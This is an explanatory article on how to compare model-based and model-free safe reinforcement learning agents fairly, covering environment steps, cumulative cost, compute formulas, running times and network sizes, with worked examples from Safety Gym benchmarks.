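# Comparing model-based and model-free safe reinforcement learning fairly: network size, planning samples and gradient steps

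## The two kinds of safe agent and where each spends its computation

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a numerical cost for harm the agent does, such as collisions or falls. The agent has to earn as much reward as it can while keeping its cost under a limit. A robot that crosses a cluttered room quickly but hits the furniture every time earns a high reward but fails because its cost is over the limit.

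A model-free safe agent learns directly from what happens when it acts. A model-based one also learns a world model, which predicts next states, rewards and costs, and it trains or plans on those predictions. Researchers compare the two to find out which learns more safely, or from less experience. But a model-based agent usually has more trainable weights and often computes for longer, so when it does better, the cause may be the world model or the extra weights and computation. To tell which, we need to know what each agent does in a cycle of training and what each stage uses.

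### Reward, cost and the cost limit

Most of the field states its problem as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). At each step the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. The agent receives a reward and, separately, a cost. A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Write R(π) for the total reward that π earns in an average episode and C(π) for the total cost. The task is then:

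maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

A human chooses the cost limit d. Because C(π) is an average, a policy can satisfy the limit and still exceed it in some episodes.

Many algorithms train on discounted totals, which multiply each reward or cost by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step of delay. A policy that incurs 0.025 units of cost per step accumulates 25 over a 1,000-step episode, but only about 2.5 as a discounted total with γ = 0.99. A cost limit of 25 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which total it applies to. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) evaluates agents on the undiscounted sum, as does most later work on its benchmark.

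The CMDP defines what makes a policy safe, but not how much harm an agent may do while learning one. To measure that harm, Ray and colleagues recommend the cost rate, which is the cumulative cost (all the cost incurred during training) divided by the number of environment steps. An environment step is one step of the real task or of the benchmark simulator. They concede that a run whose cost swings wildly can have the same cost rate as a steady one.

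### The Lagrangian method

A designer who discourages unsafe behavior by subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward can't tell before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent behaves dangerously, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing useful. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) explains the alternative with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. The designer sets an acceptable collision rate, rather than a fixed fine, and raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

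In the Lagrangian method the fine is a number λ ≥ 0, the Lagrange multiplier. Training looks for a policy that maximises

R(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

while a slower process adjusts λ. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the guide to a widely used software library for safe reinforcement learning, gives the usual rule:

new λ = max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d))

Here η is a learning rate. While cost exceeds the limit, λ rises and the policy gives up reward to avoid cost. Once cost falls below the limit, λ shrinks, possibly to zero. With d = 25, η = 0.035 and a measured cost of 45 per episode, one update adds 0.7 to λ. SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of another such library, describes an implementation with the same limit and learning rate that passes the update through Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step, so the first change is about 0.035 however far cost exceeds the limit.

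The method takes little computation, since λ is a single number, but it reacts late. It raises λ only after cost exceeds the limit d, and λ then stays high for a while after cost has dropped, so cost tends to oscillate around d. A common remedy is a PID controller, which also responds to the current excess and to how fast cost is rising. Neither update rule guarantees that the agent stays under the limit during training. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that the best value of λ depends heavily on the task and that neither rule consistently beat the other.

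### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

Much of the evidence comes from two related benchmarks. In the first, Safety Gym, released by OpenAI in 2019, the simulated robot is Point, which turns and drives on a flat plane, Car, which has two driven wheels, or Doggo, which walks on four legs. The robot must reach a series of goal positions, press the correct buttons or push a box to a target while avoiding hazards (marked areas on the floor), fragile vases, pillars and moving objects called gremlins. By default, an episode lasts 1,000 steps, the layout changes every episode, and each step with an unsafe contact adds 1 to the episode's cost. The usual cost limit of 25 therefore allows 25 unsafe steps per episode, or a cost rate of 0.025. The second, *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), rebuilt the suite on a supported physics engine and added robots, speed-limited running tasks and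 better camera input. In a name such as SafetyPointGoal1, "Point" is the robot, "Goal" is the task and "1" is the difficulty level.

Ji and colleagues report that PPO, a standard algorithm, incurred 1.9 times the allowed cost on SafetyPointGoal1 and 16 times on the Car button task when it had no constraint. In Ray and colleagues' tests across the 18 constrained tasks of the original suite, the Lagrangian version of PPO kept close to the limit but earned only 24% of the unconstrained version's return.

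### Two model-free agents

PPO-Lagrangian adds a multiplier to proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It trains a policy network, which chooses actions, and two critic networks, which predict future reward and future cost.

A cycle begins with data collection. In Ray and colleagues' set-up, the Point and Car agents run the current policy for 30,000 environment steps, or 30 episodes. This is the only stage that adds to cumulative cost, because the robot can't hit anything in the other stages. Each decision takes little computation, just one pass through the policy network.

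The agent then works out an advantage for each action, an estimate of how much better the action turned out than the critic had predicted. It does this once for reward and once for cost. OmniSafe's *The Lagrange Algorithms* combines them as the reward advantage minus λ times the cost advantage. Actions with a high combined value become more likely and the rest less so. These changes happen through gradient steps, each a small adjustment of a network's weights computed from a batch of data. The critics take gradient steps of their own towards the rewards and costs that actually followed. The multiplier moves once per cycle. (OmniSafe's explanation puts that update after the policy's and its list of functions puts it before. For counting resources the order is irrelevant.)

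PPO-Lagrangian then discards the data. It is an on-policy method, so it learns only from actions chosen by the current policy or a very recent version of it. Its objective multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one, and clips that ratio to limit how far one batch can move the policy. Data from much older policies would mostly fall outside the clipping range, so the next cycle needs another 30,000 steps in the environment. A full run of 10 million steps contains about 333 cycles, and an agent that averages exactly the permitted cost throughout takes 250,000 unsafe steps. Ray and colleagues call it a fundamental limit that model-free methods without stored data must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them.

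SAC-Lagrangian avoids part of that problem by reusing its data. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is an off-policy method, so it can learn from actions that earlier policies chose. The agent takes one or more environment steps, adds them to a replay buffer, and draws a random batch from the whole buffer for each update. A collision from early in training can therefore help train the cost critic much later, without further interaction with the environment.

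SAC's critics predict the total that will follow a particular action in a particular state. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, whose own agent uses SAC as its learner, set out the updates:

- The reward critic moves towards the observed reward plus the discounted value of the next state. A slowly changing copy of the critic supplies that value, which keeps the target stable. SAC trains two reward critics and uses the lower estimate, to counter optimism.
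- The policy moves towards actions with a high predicted value, with a bonus for staying random enough to explore.

The Lagrangian version also trains a cost critic and subtracts λ times its prediction from the value that the policy is trained to maximize. The multiplier λ follows the same rule as before, using the cost of recent episodes. *OmniSafe* (2023), the paper that introduced the library, lists SAC-Lagrangian among its off-policy algorithms. SAC-Lagrangian earned a reward of about 2,834 at zero cost on a speed-limited running task with the HalfCheetah robot.

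SAC-Lagrangian takes environment steps and accumulates cost when it acts, and takes gradient steps when it learns. The designer can choose how many gradient steps it takes per environment step, such as one or twenty, and this number is called the update-to-data ratio. PPO can also make extra passes over a batch, but clipping soon limits the benefit. More of SAC-Lagrangian's weights are needed only for training, because the deployed policy doesn't use the reward critics, the cost critic or their slowly updated copies.

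### An agent that trains on imagined data

Background planning uses a world model between decisions to train a policy that then acts without search. Thomas, Luo and Ma's agent, Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO), is a clear example because its learner is SAC.

SMBPO runs its policy for one episode and stores the result, which uses environment steps and incurs real cost, just as in the model-free agents. SMBPO then refits its world model, an ensemble of networks that each predict a range of possible next states. Refitting takes several passes over all the data collected so far, which adds gradient steps that SAC-Lagrangian does not take.

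For every step in the episode just collected, SMBPO next draws states from the replay buffer and rolls the policy forward from them inside the world model, for 10 steps in Thomas and colleagues' experiments. Each predicted step, called an imagined transition, uses computation but no environment steps, and an imagined collision adds nothing to cumulative cost. SMBPO then updates the critics and the policy with gradient steps on a mixture of real and imagined data. After training, the agent needs only its policy network to act, so a decision takes as little computation as in SAC-Lagrangian.

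SMBPO gives every unsafe state a permanent penalty instead of using a multiplier and a cost limit. In theory, the penalty is large enough that no reward could make a violation worthwhile. A violation also ends the episode. The goal is to avoid violations altogether rather than keep average cost under 25. Jayant and Bhatnagar, in *Model-based Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via a Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithm*, stay closer to the CMDP by training PPO-Lagrangian on imagined data. They point out that world-model errors accumulate, so imagined rollouts have to be short, and a short rollout understates the cost of a whole episode. Ten steps at a cost of 1 each total only 10, so even a policy that was unsafe at every step would meet a limit of 25. The limit therefore needs rescaling for imagined data.

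### An agent that searches before it acts

Decision-time planning uses the world model at the moment of choice. The agent tries out candidate action sequences in the model, executes the first action of a good one, and searches again at the next decision. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, built an agent with variants of both types, one of which plans in the background and the others at decision time. For the search they use the constrained cross-entropy method, which Min Wen and Ufuk Topcu introduced in 2018. With SafeDreamer's settings it works as follows:

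1. Draw 500 sequences of 15 actions from a normal distribution with its own mean and spread for each step of the plan. If observations are sensor readings and not images, add 25 sequences from a policy that SafeDreamer trains on reward alone.
2. Run every sequence through the world model and predict its reward and cost. Divide the predicted cost by 15 and multiply by the episode length, to estimate the cost of a whole episode at that rate.
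3. Count the sequences whose estimate is below the limit. If there are too few, rank all the sequences by cost, lowest first. If there are enough, discard the unsafe ones and rank the rest by reward.
4. Keep the best few and refit the distribution's mean and spread to them.
5. After six rounds, sample a sequence from the final distribution and execute its first action.

The rescaling in step 2 deals with the short-rollout problem and makes the search strict. One full unit of predicted cost within 15 steps scales up to about 67 per 1,000-step episode, so a limit of 25 rules the sequence out. The ranking rule in step 3 lets the method work even when nearly every early guess is dangerous, because the search prioritizes safety until it has enough safe sequences, then reward. One SafeDreamer variant uses the multiplier again here, ranking the safe sequences by reward minus λ times cost, with a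 cost critic to account for danger beyond the fifteenth step.

A single decision takes about 45,000 steps of the world model, while a model-free agent needs one pass through its policy. The agent repeats this search during training and whenever it is used afterwards. SafeDreamer repeats each chosen action for four environment steps (an action repeat of 4), so a 1,000-step episode needs 250 searches. Huang and colleagues added the background-planning variant because search was too slow for some real-time uses.

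Even with search, SafeDreamer stores its experience and takes gradient steps on its world model, its critics and its reward-only policy, partly on imagined rollouts. The networks it uses to act are also harder to separate from those it uses to train. When it plans at decision time, the world model and critics help to choose every action. Even the background variant needs part of the world model to act, because its policy takes the model's compressed summary of the observations as input instead of the observations themselves.

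### The resources side by side

Running time and tuning runs are resources used by the experiment as a whole. Running time depends on hardware as much as on the algorithm. Huang and colleagues trained each SafeDreamer agent on one graphics processor, while Spoor and colleagues ran PPO-based agents mostly on ordinary processors, at about 23 core-hours a run, so the hours are hard to compare. Published results often leave out tuning runs, which are the trial runs used to choose settings. A careful search can take many runs even for a single setting. Spoor and colleagues tried 25 fixed values of λ on eight tasks with ten random seeds each, which took 2,000 of the study's 2,480 runs.

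| Resource | PPO-Lagrangian | SAC-Lagrangian | Background planner | Decision-time planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment steps | Yes; discards data after each cycle | Yes; reuses stored data | Yes; also fits the world model to them | Yes; also fits the world model to them |
| Cumulative cost | Yes, while collecting data | Yes, while collecting data | Yes, but none from imagined data | Yes, but none from the search |
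| Parameters | Policy and critics | Policy, critics and slow copies | Policy, critics and world model | World model, usually with critics and a policy |
| Gradient steps | Policy and critics | Policy and critics, as many per environment step as the designer chooses | Policy, critics and world model | World model, plus any critics and policy |
| Imagined transitions | None | None | Yes, between decisions | Yes, before every action; in SafeDreamer also for training |
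| Computation per decision | One policy pass | One policy pass | One policy pass, sometimes with part of the world model | A full search through the world model |
| Running time | Yes | Yes | Yes, with added model training and imagined rollouts | Yes, with added model training and search |
| Tuning runs | Yes | Yes | Yes, with world-model and rollout settings to choose | Yes, with world-model and search settings to choose |

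## Deciding what to hold equal, and why not everything can be

A model-based and a model-free agent can differ in every resource in the table above. The resources to equalize depend on what the comparison has to show. Researchers make four main claims for model-based safe agents, and testing each one requires a different budget.

| Claim | Hold equal | Let differ, but report |
|---|---|---|
| It needs fewer interactions or causes fewer violations | Environment steps | Total computation |
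| It is cheaper to train | Total training computation | Environment steps and cumulative cost |
| The learned model causes the gain | Everything except the model | The computation that the model uses |
| It does better under a real-time limit | Computation per decision | Training computation and environment steps |

### What each claim requires

A claim about interactions or violations requires the same number of environment steps for both agents, counted from the first random action and including any pretraining. *SafeExplorer* (2026) describes an agent with a separate recovery policy that takes over when the robot is in danger. For the simulated HalfCheetah robot, pretraining the recovery policy took 5 million steps and involved 168 falls, and the main training took another 8 million steps. The paper lists the two totals separately, but a comparison that left out the pretraining would make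 the agent look safer than it was.

Comparing agents after the same number of steps isn't enough, because an agent that achieves nothing can have a low cost. In *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) compared their model-based agent, SPOWL, with six others after 5 million steps. On SafetyPointButton1, SafeDreamer had a lower cost rate than SPOWL (0.0159 against 0.0269) but also a much lower reward (0.1 against 10.0). Researchers therefore have to report cumulative cost together with reward, or count each agent's violations until it reaches the same reward.

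To support a claim that one agent takes less computation to train, a researcher can give both agents the same total computation and compare what they achieve. Or they can set a target reward and cost limit and compare how much computation each agent needs to meet them. Environment steps are a poor measure of computation. According to *RobustRLlib* (2026), PPO took 0.80 hours for 2 million steps on a simulated walking task, while SAC took 1.60 hours for 1 million steps on the same type of GPU.

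The claim that the learned model causes the gain requires the strictest comparison. It needs a no-model control that runs the model-based agent's own learner without imagined data but with the same number of gradient steps, policy and critic sizes, inputs, cost limit and tuning effort. Without this control, a model-based agent that takes ten gradient steps per environment step might beat a model-free agent that takes one just because of the extra gradient steps. Even with the control, total computation stays unequal, because only the model-based agent trains and runs a model.

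If a claim is about a real-time limit, both agents should have the same time between an observation and the next action, on the same hardware. A planner that takes too long then has to search less. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of a computer network policy that needs 100 milliseconds per decision, which may be fine for rerouting traffic every 5 seconds but is useless for a scheduler that has to act in under a millisecond. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports training time separately from time per action. Policy training took about 4 hours for a simulated unicycle and 12 to 13 hours for a quadrotor, while each action took microseconds. The researchers timed the actions after the software had compiled and warmed up, because including that startup time would have made the first few look far too slow.

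### A formula for total training computation

Because running time varies with the hardware and the code, a researcher who wants to equalize computation also needs a count of arithmetic operations. For networks made of fully connected layers, a good estimate is:

total operations ≈ Σ (6 × N × B × G) + Σ (2 × N × F)

N is the number of weights in a network, B is the number of examples in each gradient step, and G is the number of gradient steps. F is the number of forward passes the network makes without learning from them, for instance to choose an action or to predict an imagined transition. Each sum runs over all the agent's networks, because the policy, critics and world model may have different sizes and take different numbers of gradient steps.

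The 2 and the 6 come from counting the operations for a single weight. A forward pass multiplies the weight by an input and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. Learning also requires a backward pass, which computes how the error depends on each layer's weights and inputs. Those two calculations take about two operations each, so the total is about six. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) used this estimate for language models. *CWM* (2025) contains a derivation that holds for any linear layer, so the rule also applies to the small fully connected networks that many safe agents use.

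Some passes are easy to overlook:

- The slowly updated copies of SAC's critics don't learn by gradient steps, but they make a forward pass for every training example, which adds 2N.
- When SAC updates its policy, the gradient passes through the critics without changing their weights. This adds about 4N per example for each critic involved.
- An imagined transition needs a forward pass through the world model and usually one through the policy. If the world model is an ensemble, only the members that make a prediction count. MBPPO-Lagrangian, the agent that Jayant and Bhatnagar built, trains every member but picks one at random for each imagined step.

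In a made-up example, a model-free agent has 200,000 trainable weights in total and takes one gradient step on 256 examples for each of 1 million environment steps. Learning takes 6 × 200,000 × 256 × 1,000,000, or about 3.1 × 10¹⁴, operations. Choosing actions adds at most about 0.1%.

Training a world model with 1 million weights at the same rate adds about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations. If the agent also searches before it acts, with SafeDreamer's 45,000 world-model steps per decision and one decision for every four environment steps, it makes 250,000 searches. These take 2 × 1,000,000 × 45,000 × 250,000 operations, or about 2.3 × 10¹⁶. The planning agent then uses about 79 times as much computation as the model-free agent, and search accounts for 92% of the planning agent's total.

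Simpler formulas for training computation leave out the search. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, treated it as proportional to model size times environment interactions. Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, multiplied model size by the amount of data and the update-to-data ratio, ignoring batch size because a GPU can process a batch's examples in parallel. Both formulas work for the model-free agents in these studies because learning takes nearly all of their computation. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, noted that a model-based agent may need an extra term for planning steps, and left such agents to future work.

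### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that a network uses each weight once per example. A convolutional network, which processes images, applies the same weights at many positions, and a recurrent network, which has a memory, applies them again at every time step. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) reports 149 operations per weight and training example for a recurrent translation network and 1,111 for a common type of image network. The formula's 6 would be too low by factors of about 25 and 185, respectively. This matters for any agent that takes camera images as input and for Dreamer-style world models, which are recurrent. Zheng and colleagues, whose agents use convolutional networks, avoid the problem by counting the operations per frame and multiplying by the number of frames. The same approach works for a world model if the researcher counts training passes and imagined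 steps separately.

The formula also leaves out the simulator's physics and image rendering, which sometimes take up most of the training time. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) describes versions of PPO-Lagrangian that use CLIP, a model that relates images to text, to score what the robot sees. On tasks in the Bullet simulator, where the ordinary agent doesn't render any images, rendering and scoring made training take about 4.5 times as long. On a driving task, training took 20 to 22% longer, or 6.5% longer when the agent used CLIP only at every fourth step. A formula that covers only the agent's policy and critics would show no change in any of these cases.

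Operations also take longer when the GPU can't do them at the same time. Fu and colleagues point out that a larger network mostly adds work that a GPU can do in parallel, while a higher update-to-data ratio adds gradient steps that must run one after another. Two agents with the same number of operations can therefore have different running times. The steps within an imagined rollout must also run in order.

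Equal amounts of imagined data don't guarantee equal training time either. *Simple, Good, Fast* (2025) introduced a world-model agent that trains in about a quarter of the time DreamerV3 takes, though both are model-based agents that use 1.5 billion imagined steps. The figure is approximate because the researchers converted times between different GPUs.

Neither operation counts nor running time is enough alone, so a careful comparison includes both. *FlashSAC* (2026) splits running time into environment interaction, which includes the physics simulation, and algorithm updates, which include choosing actions. For a decision-time planner, it makes sense to also time the search separately.

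### A running-time comparison worked through

Jayant and Bhatnagar published unusually clear running times for four agents, each run for 450,000 environment steps. PPO-Lagrangian and constrained policy optimization (CPO), which restricts each policy update to keep the expected cost under the limit, are model-free. Their own MBPPO-Lagrangian and safe-LOOP are both model-based.

| Agent | Use of a world model | Running time for 450,000 steps | Relative to PPO-Lagrangian |
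|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | None | 188 s (3 minutes) | 1 |
| CPO | None | 266 s (4 minutes) | 1.4 |
| MBPPO-Lagrangian | Background planning | 21,421 s (6 hours) | About 114 |
| safe-LOOP | Decision-time planning | 183,156 s (51 hours) | About 975 |

PPO-Lagrangian ran at about 2,400 steps per second. At that speed it could have taken about 51 million steps in the 21,421 seconds MBPPO-Lagrangian needed for 450,000, but it converged after about 2 million steps, in 849 seconds. MBPPO-Lagrangian had reached a similar reward by the end of its run, so it took about 25 times as long to get a comparable policy. That is a fairer estimate of the extra time than the factor of 114, which compares time per environment step.

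The hardware wasn't equal either. The model-free agents collected data on 8 CPUs at once, while the model-based agents didn't use parallel collection. Eight CPUs speed up collection by a factor of eight at most. MBPPO-Lagrangian acts with an ordinary policy, so it should need no more than 8 × 188 seconds, or about 1,500 seconds, to collect the 450,000 steps on one CPU. Parallel collection would then have saved it at most about 1,300 seconds, or 6% of its running time. Jayant and Bhatnagar likewise attribute most of the time to learning the model. This calculation doesn't work for safe-LOOP, which has to search before each action during data collection.

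More recent measurements also show long training times for model-based agents. *PIGDreamer* (2025) reports an average of 27.5 hours for SafeDreamer over five Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with 2 million training iterations each. PIGDreamer itself, which trains a second world model, took 33.7 hours, only 22% longer. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports about 3.2 hours for PPO-Lagrangian on one GPU, on a task where a four-legged robot has to keep to a speed limit. The tasks and run lengths differ, so the ratio of 27.5 to 3.2 doesn't measure how much training time a world model adds.

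A comparison within one study is more informative. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gave a model-free agent, MR.Q, and a model-based agent, Newt, 10 million environment steps each. MR.Q reached higher returns in less running time, and the paper attributes Newt's delay to learning the model and generating rollouts. The tasks had no safety constraint, but model-based agents in safe reinforcement learning do the same kind of extra work.

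### Why equal computation conflicts with equal exposure to harm

In safe reinforcement learning, extra environment steps bring extra harm. Suppose an agent takes s seconds per environment step and has a cost rate of ρ. In T seconds it takes T/s steps and accumulates a cost of ρT/s. If a model-free agent (F) and a model-based agent (B) have the same running time, then:

cumulative cost of F ÷ cumulative cost of B = (ρ_F ÷ ρ_B) × (s_B ÷ s_F)

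For PPO-Lagrangian and MBPPO-Lagrangian, s_B ÷ s_F is about 114, so PPO-Lagrangian would need a cost rate about 114 times lower than MBPPO-Lagrangian's to do no more harm in the same time. Jayant and Bhatnagar used a cost limit of 18 for episodes of 750 steps, which allows a cost rate of 0.024 per step. If both agents had exactly that rate, MBPPO-Lagrangian would take 10,800 unsafe steps in its six hours and PPO-Lagrangian would take about 1.2 million.

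Equal environment steps remove this problem, but they give the model-based agent 114 times as much running time. If it then earns more reward, a critic can reasonably ask how well the model-free agent would have done with the extra computation. Latyshev and colleagues, who gave every agent 5 million steps, acknowledge that their planner needs more computation than purely model-free methods.

A researcher might try to close the gap by giving the model-free agent a larger network or more gradient steps for each environment step, but this can't make everything equal. Both changes use more computation without causing more violations, and Fu and colleagues study how best to divide a budget between network size and gradient steps. If both agents take the same number of environment steps, train the same total number of weights, and take the same number of gradient steps on batches of the same size,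 the learning term in the formula is the same for both. The model-based agent still has to run its world model to imagine transitions or search, so its total is higher unless it never uses the model. To equalize total computation as well, the researcher has to cut the model-based agent's weights, gradient steps or batch size, which makes one of the other budgets unequal.

One way to deal with the conflict is to combine the resources into a joint budget. Fu and colleagues use C + δD, where C is computation, D is the amount of data, and δ is the weight given to data relative to computation, which can be expressed in running time. Jayant and Bhatnagar's figures allow a rough estimate of the δ at which the two kinds of agent break even. To reach a similar reward, MBPPO-Lagrangian took about 20,600 more seconds than PPO-Lagrangian but about 1.55 million fewer environment steps, which is about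 13 milliseconds of extra running time for each step saved. The model-based agent has the lower total if each environment step is given a weight greater than that.

A comparison of safe agents also has to account for harm. If PPO-Lagrangian takes exactly as many unsafe steps as its limit permits, it takes 48,000 of them over 2 million steps. Jayant and Bhatnagar found about 60% fewer violations with their agent, which would avoid roughly 29,000 of those steps. The extra running time comes to about 0.7 seconds per violation avoided. That is well worth it for a robot that might injure someone or break an expensive part, but it might not be worth anything for a simulated one.

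### Are simulator steps free?

Some researchers would object that simulated collisions don't hurt anyone and simulated steps take almost no time. If so, only computation matters, and a model-free agent should get as many steps as it can complete in the available time.

Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, make a version of this argument for policies that are trained in simulation and then moved to a different setting. They compared PPO, SAC and TD-MPC2, a model-based agent that plans before it acts, on 18 control tasks without safety constraints. SAC and TD-MPC2 generally needed fewer environment steps, but PPO often reached good performance in less running time. Much of PPO's advantage came from running 2,048 copies of the environment in parallel, while the other two agents ran one each.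 Hamed and colleagues chose these settings because they are standard, and they suggest testing parallel versions of the other agents next. Their running-time graphs also highlight the best of each algorithm's six runs, while their graphs by environment step show the average. The study is therefore good evidence that the ranking can change depending on whether the budget is measured in environment steps or running time, but weaker evidence that PPO is inherently faster.

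Lim and Yoo (2026), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, found a similar trade-off between model-free set-ups on Safety Gym-style tasks. Running thousands of environments at once generally gave lower rewards than the standard set-up for the same number of steps. With 8,000 environments, though, the agents reached comparable rewards in much less time. One of their experiments shows how an agent can buy reward with simulator steps. They trained CPO with a cost limit of 25 and a safety margin to allow for errors in estimating cost:

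| Parallel environments | Total environment steps | Relative running time | Final reward | Final cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10 million | 1 | 7.6 | 13.9 |
| 8,000 | 40 million | 3.2 | 18.8 | 21.2 |

Both policies meet the limit, and the second is much better at the task. But at these final cost rates, 10 million steps would contain about 140,000 unsafe steps, and 40 million would contain about 850,000. That trade-off is sensible if the robot exists only in the simulator, but no one would accept it on a real robot.

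The objection therefore holds for projects in which a team trains entirely in a simulator, trusts it enough to deploy the result, and does no further learning, because violations during training are then harmless. The team should compare agents at equal computation and judge the final policies on reward and cost. It should still measure the simulator's running time, because steps that require rendering may be slow.

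But the objection doesn't apply to claims that an agent learns more safely or from less experience. Those claims are about settings where steps are expensive or dangerous, and the benchmark simulator stands in for such a setting. If the agent could take unlimited steps in the simulator, there would also be less reason to learn a world model, since the agent could often search in the simulator itself.

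Converting simulator steps into robot time can change which agent finishes first. In *SafeExplorer*, 8 million HalfCheetah steps took about 3.5 hours on four processor cores, but at 0.05 seconds per step they would take a physical robot about 111 hours. At the same step length, the 2 million steps Jayant and Bhatnagar used for PPO-Lagrangian would take about 28 hours. Their MBPPO-Lagrangian agent's 450,000 steps would take a little over 6 hours, and adding its full 6 hours of running time brings the total to about 12. MBPPO-Lagrangian was 25 times slower in the simulator, but it would finish in less than half of PPO-Lagrangian's time on the robot, assuming both learned as well there as in simulation.

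## Matching network size

To account for the extra weights in its agent's world model, the SafeDreamer paper made the model-free networks about 100 times larger. Jayant and Bhatnagar kept the model-free networks small, although their agent's world model has about 50 times as many weights as its policy and critics combined. Whether either comparison is fair depends on which networks hold the extra weights and whether a model-free agent could have used more weights.

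### Counting the parameters

A fully connected layer with n inputs and m outputs has n × m weights and one bias for each output. For a network with n₀ inputs, hidden layers of n₁, n₂ and so on, and n_L outputs, the total is:

parameters = Σ (n_{i−1} + 1) × n_i, summed over i = 1 to L

The examples below assume a robot with 60 sensor readings and 2 actions. *SB-TRPO* (2025) uses the SafePO library's default policy, which has two hidden layers of 64 units. For this robot, the policy has 61 × 64 + 65 × 64 + 65 × 2 = 8,194 parameters. A critic with the same hidden layers has one output, so it has 8,129 parameters. PPO-Lagrangian uses one policy and two critics, for a total of 24,452 parameters.

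Width affects the parameter count more than depth does, because the number of weights between two hidden layers grows with the square of their width. Doubling the width of the example policy to 128 triples its size to 24,578 parameters. A third layer of 64 units would add only 4,160.

### Three ways to match

If both agents have the same policy network, they can represent the same behaviors and need the same computation to act, so a better result has to come from better training. A no-model control therefore needs the same policy network as the model-based agent. It also needs the same critic networks, since the critics determine what the policy learns.

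*Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) matched networks in this way, giving every algorithm the same structure for each type of network it had, with four models in each ensemble. One baseline had the same world model as the paper's own agent, so their total network sizes also matched. PPO had no world model, so its total was smaller.

Equal policies are harder to define for an agent like SafeDreamer, which also needs its world model to act.

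Giving both agents the same total number of weights answers the objection that the model-based agent won because it was larger. But the weights serve different purposes. In the example, every environment step gives a world model 60 new sensor readings to predict, while a policy learns from a noisy estimate of how good one action was. A million extra weights may therefore improve the world model without improving the policy.

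One option is to compare each agent at its best size, which the researcher finds by trying several sizes with the same number of tuning runs per agent. This suits someone who wants to know which agent to use, but it takes a lot of compute. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) recommends choosing one width for each environment and using it for every algorithm, which takes less compute. In its test on a simulated walking task, wider networks kept improving performance, but by less each time. A shared width is fair only if the algorithms respond to width in similar ways, and studies of larger networks show that they often don't.

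### SafeDreamer's enlarged baselines

Huang and colleagues took their model-free baselines from OmniSafe and replaced the two hidden layers of 64 units with four of 512 to make the comparison with model-based agents fair. In the example, the policy grows from 8,194 parameters to 61 × 512 + 3 × 513 × 512 + 513 × 2 = 820,226. With both critics enlarged in the same way, PPO-Lagrangian has about 2.46 million parameters.

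SafeDreamer has at least 11.2 million parameters, based on the settings Huang and colleagues report. They don't give a total or the size of its recurrent memory, so an exact figure would have to come from their code. SafeDreamer's world model summarizes what the robot observes as 48 variables with 48 possible values each, which makes 2,304 inputs for the networks that use the summary. Each of these networks has five layers of 512 units, so its hidden layers have at least 2,305 × 512 + 4 × 513 × 512 parameters, or about 2.23 million. The lower bound counts the hidden layers of five such networks (the policy, two critics, and the predictors of reward and cost). It excludes the recurrent memory, the encoder and the network that reconstructs observations.

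The enlarged PPO-Lagrangian still has less than a quarter of SafeDreamer's parameters, and its policy is less than half the size of SafeDreamer's. Copying SafeDreamer's layer sizes wouldn't have closed the gap, because more than half the weights in SafeDreamer's policy come from its much larger input.

The baselines also differed from each other in network size. Huang and colleagues kept MBPPO-Lagrangian's two layers of 64 units, so PPO-Lagrangian's policy was 100 times larger than that of a model-based agent in the same experiment.

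In the two tasks with sensor readings, the model-free agents reduced their cost but struggled to earn reward. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a world model, but the enlarged networks could also have contributed. The paper doesn't report a run with the original networks, and it describes retuning only a discount factor, for two of the model-free agents.

We can't determine the effect of network size from published scores. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* reports that PPO-Lagrangian earned a reward of 12.96 at a cost of 25.80 on SafetyPointGoal1, but with a cost limit of 25, while Huang and colleagues used a limit of 2. The standard deviations were also large, at 6.95 for reward and 34.99 for cost, so a researcher would need many runs to detect a moderate effect.

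### MBPPO-Lagrangian's small policies

Jayant and Bhatnagar gave all their agents policies and critics with two layers of 64 units. Their own agent also has a world model made of eight networks, each with four layers of 200 units. Suppose each network takes the 60 sensor readings and 2 actions as input and predicts a mean and a variance for each of the next 60 readings. Each network then has 63 × 200 + 3 × 201 × 200 + 201 × 120 = 157,320 parameters, and all eight together have about 1.26 million.

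| Agent | Policy | Both critics | World model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian, two layers of 64 | 8,194 | 16,258 | None | 24,452 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, four layers of 512 | 820,226 | 1,639,426 | None | 2,459,652 |
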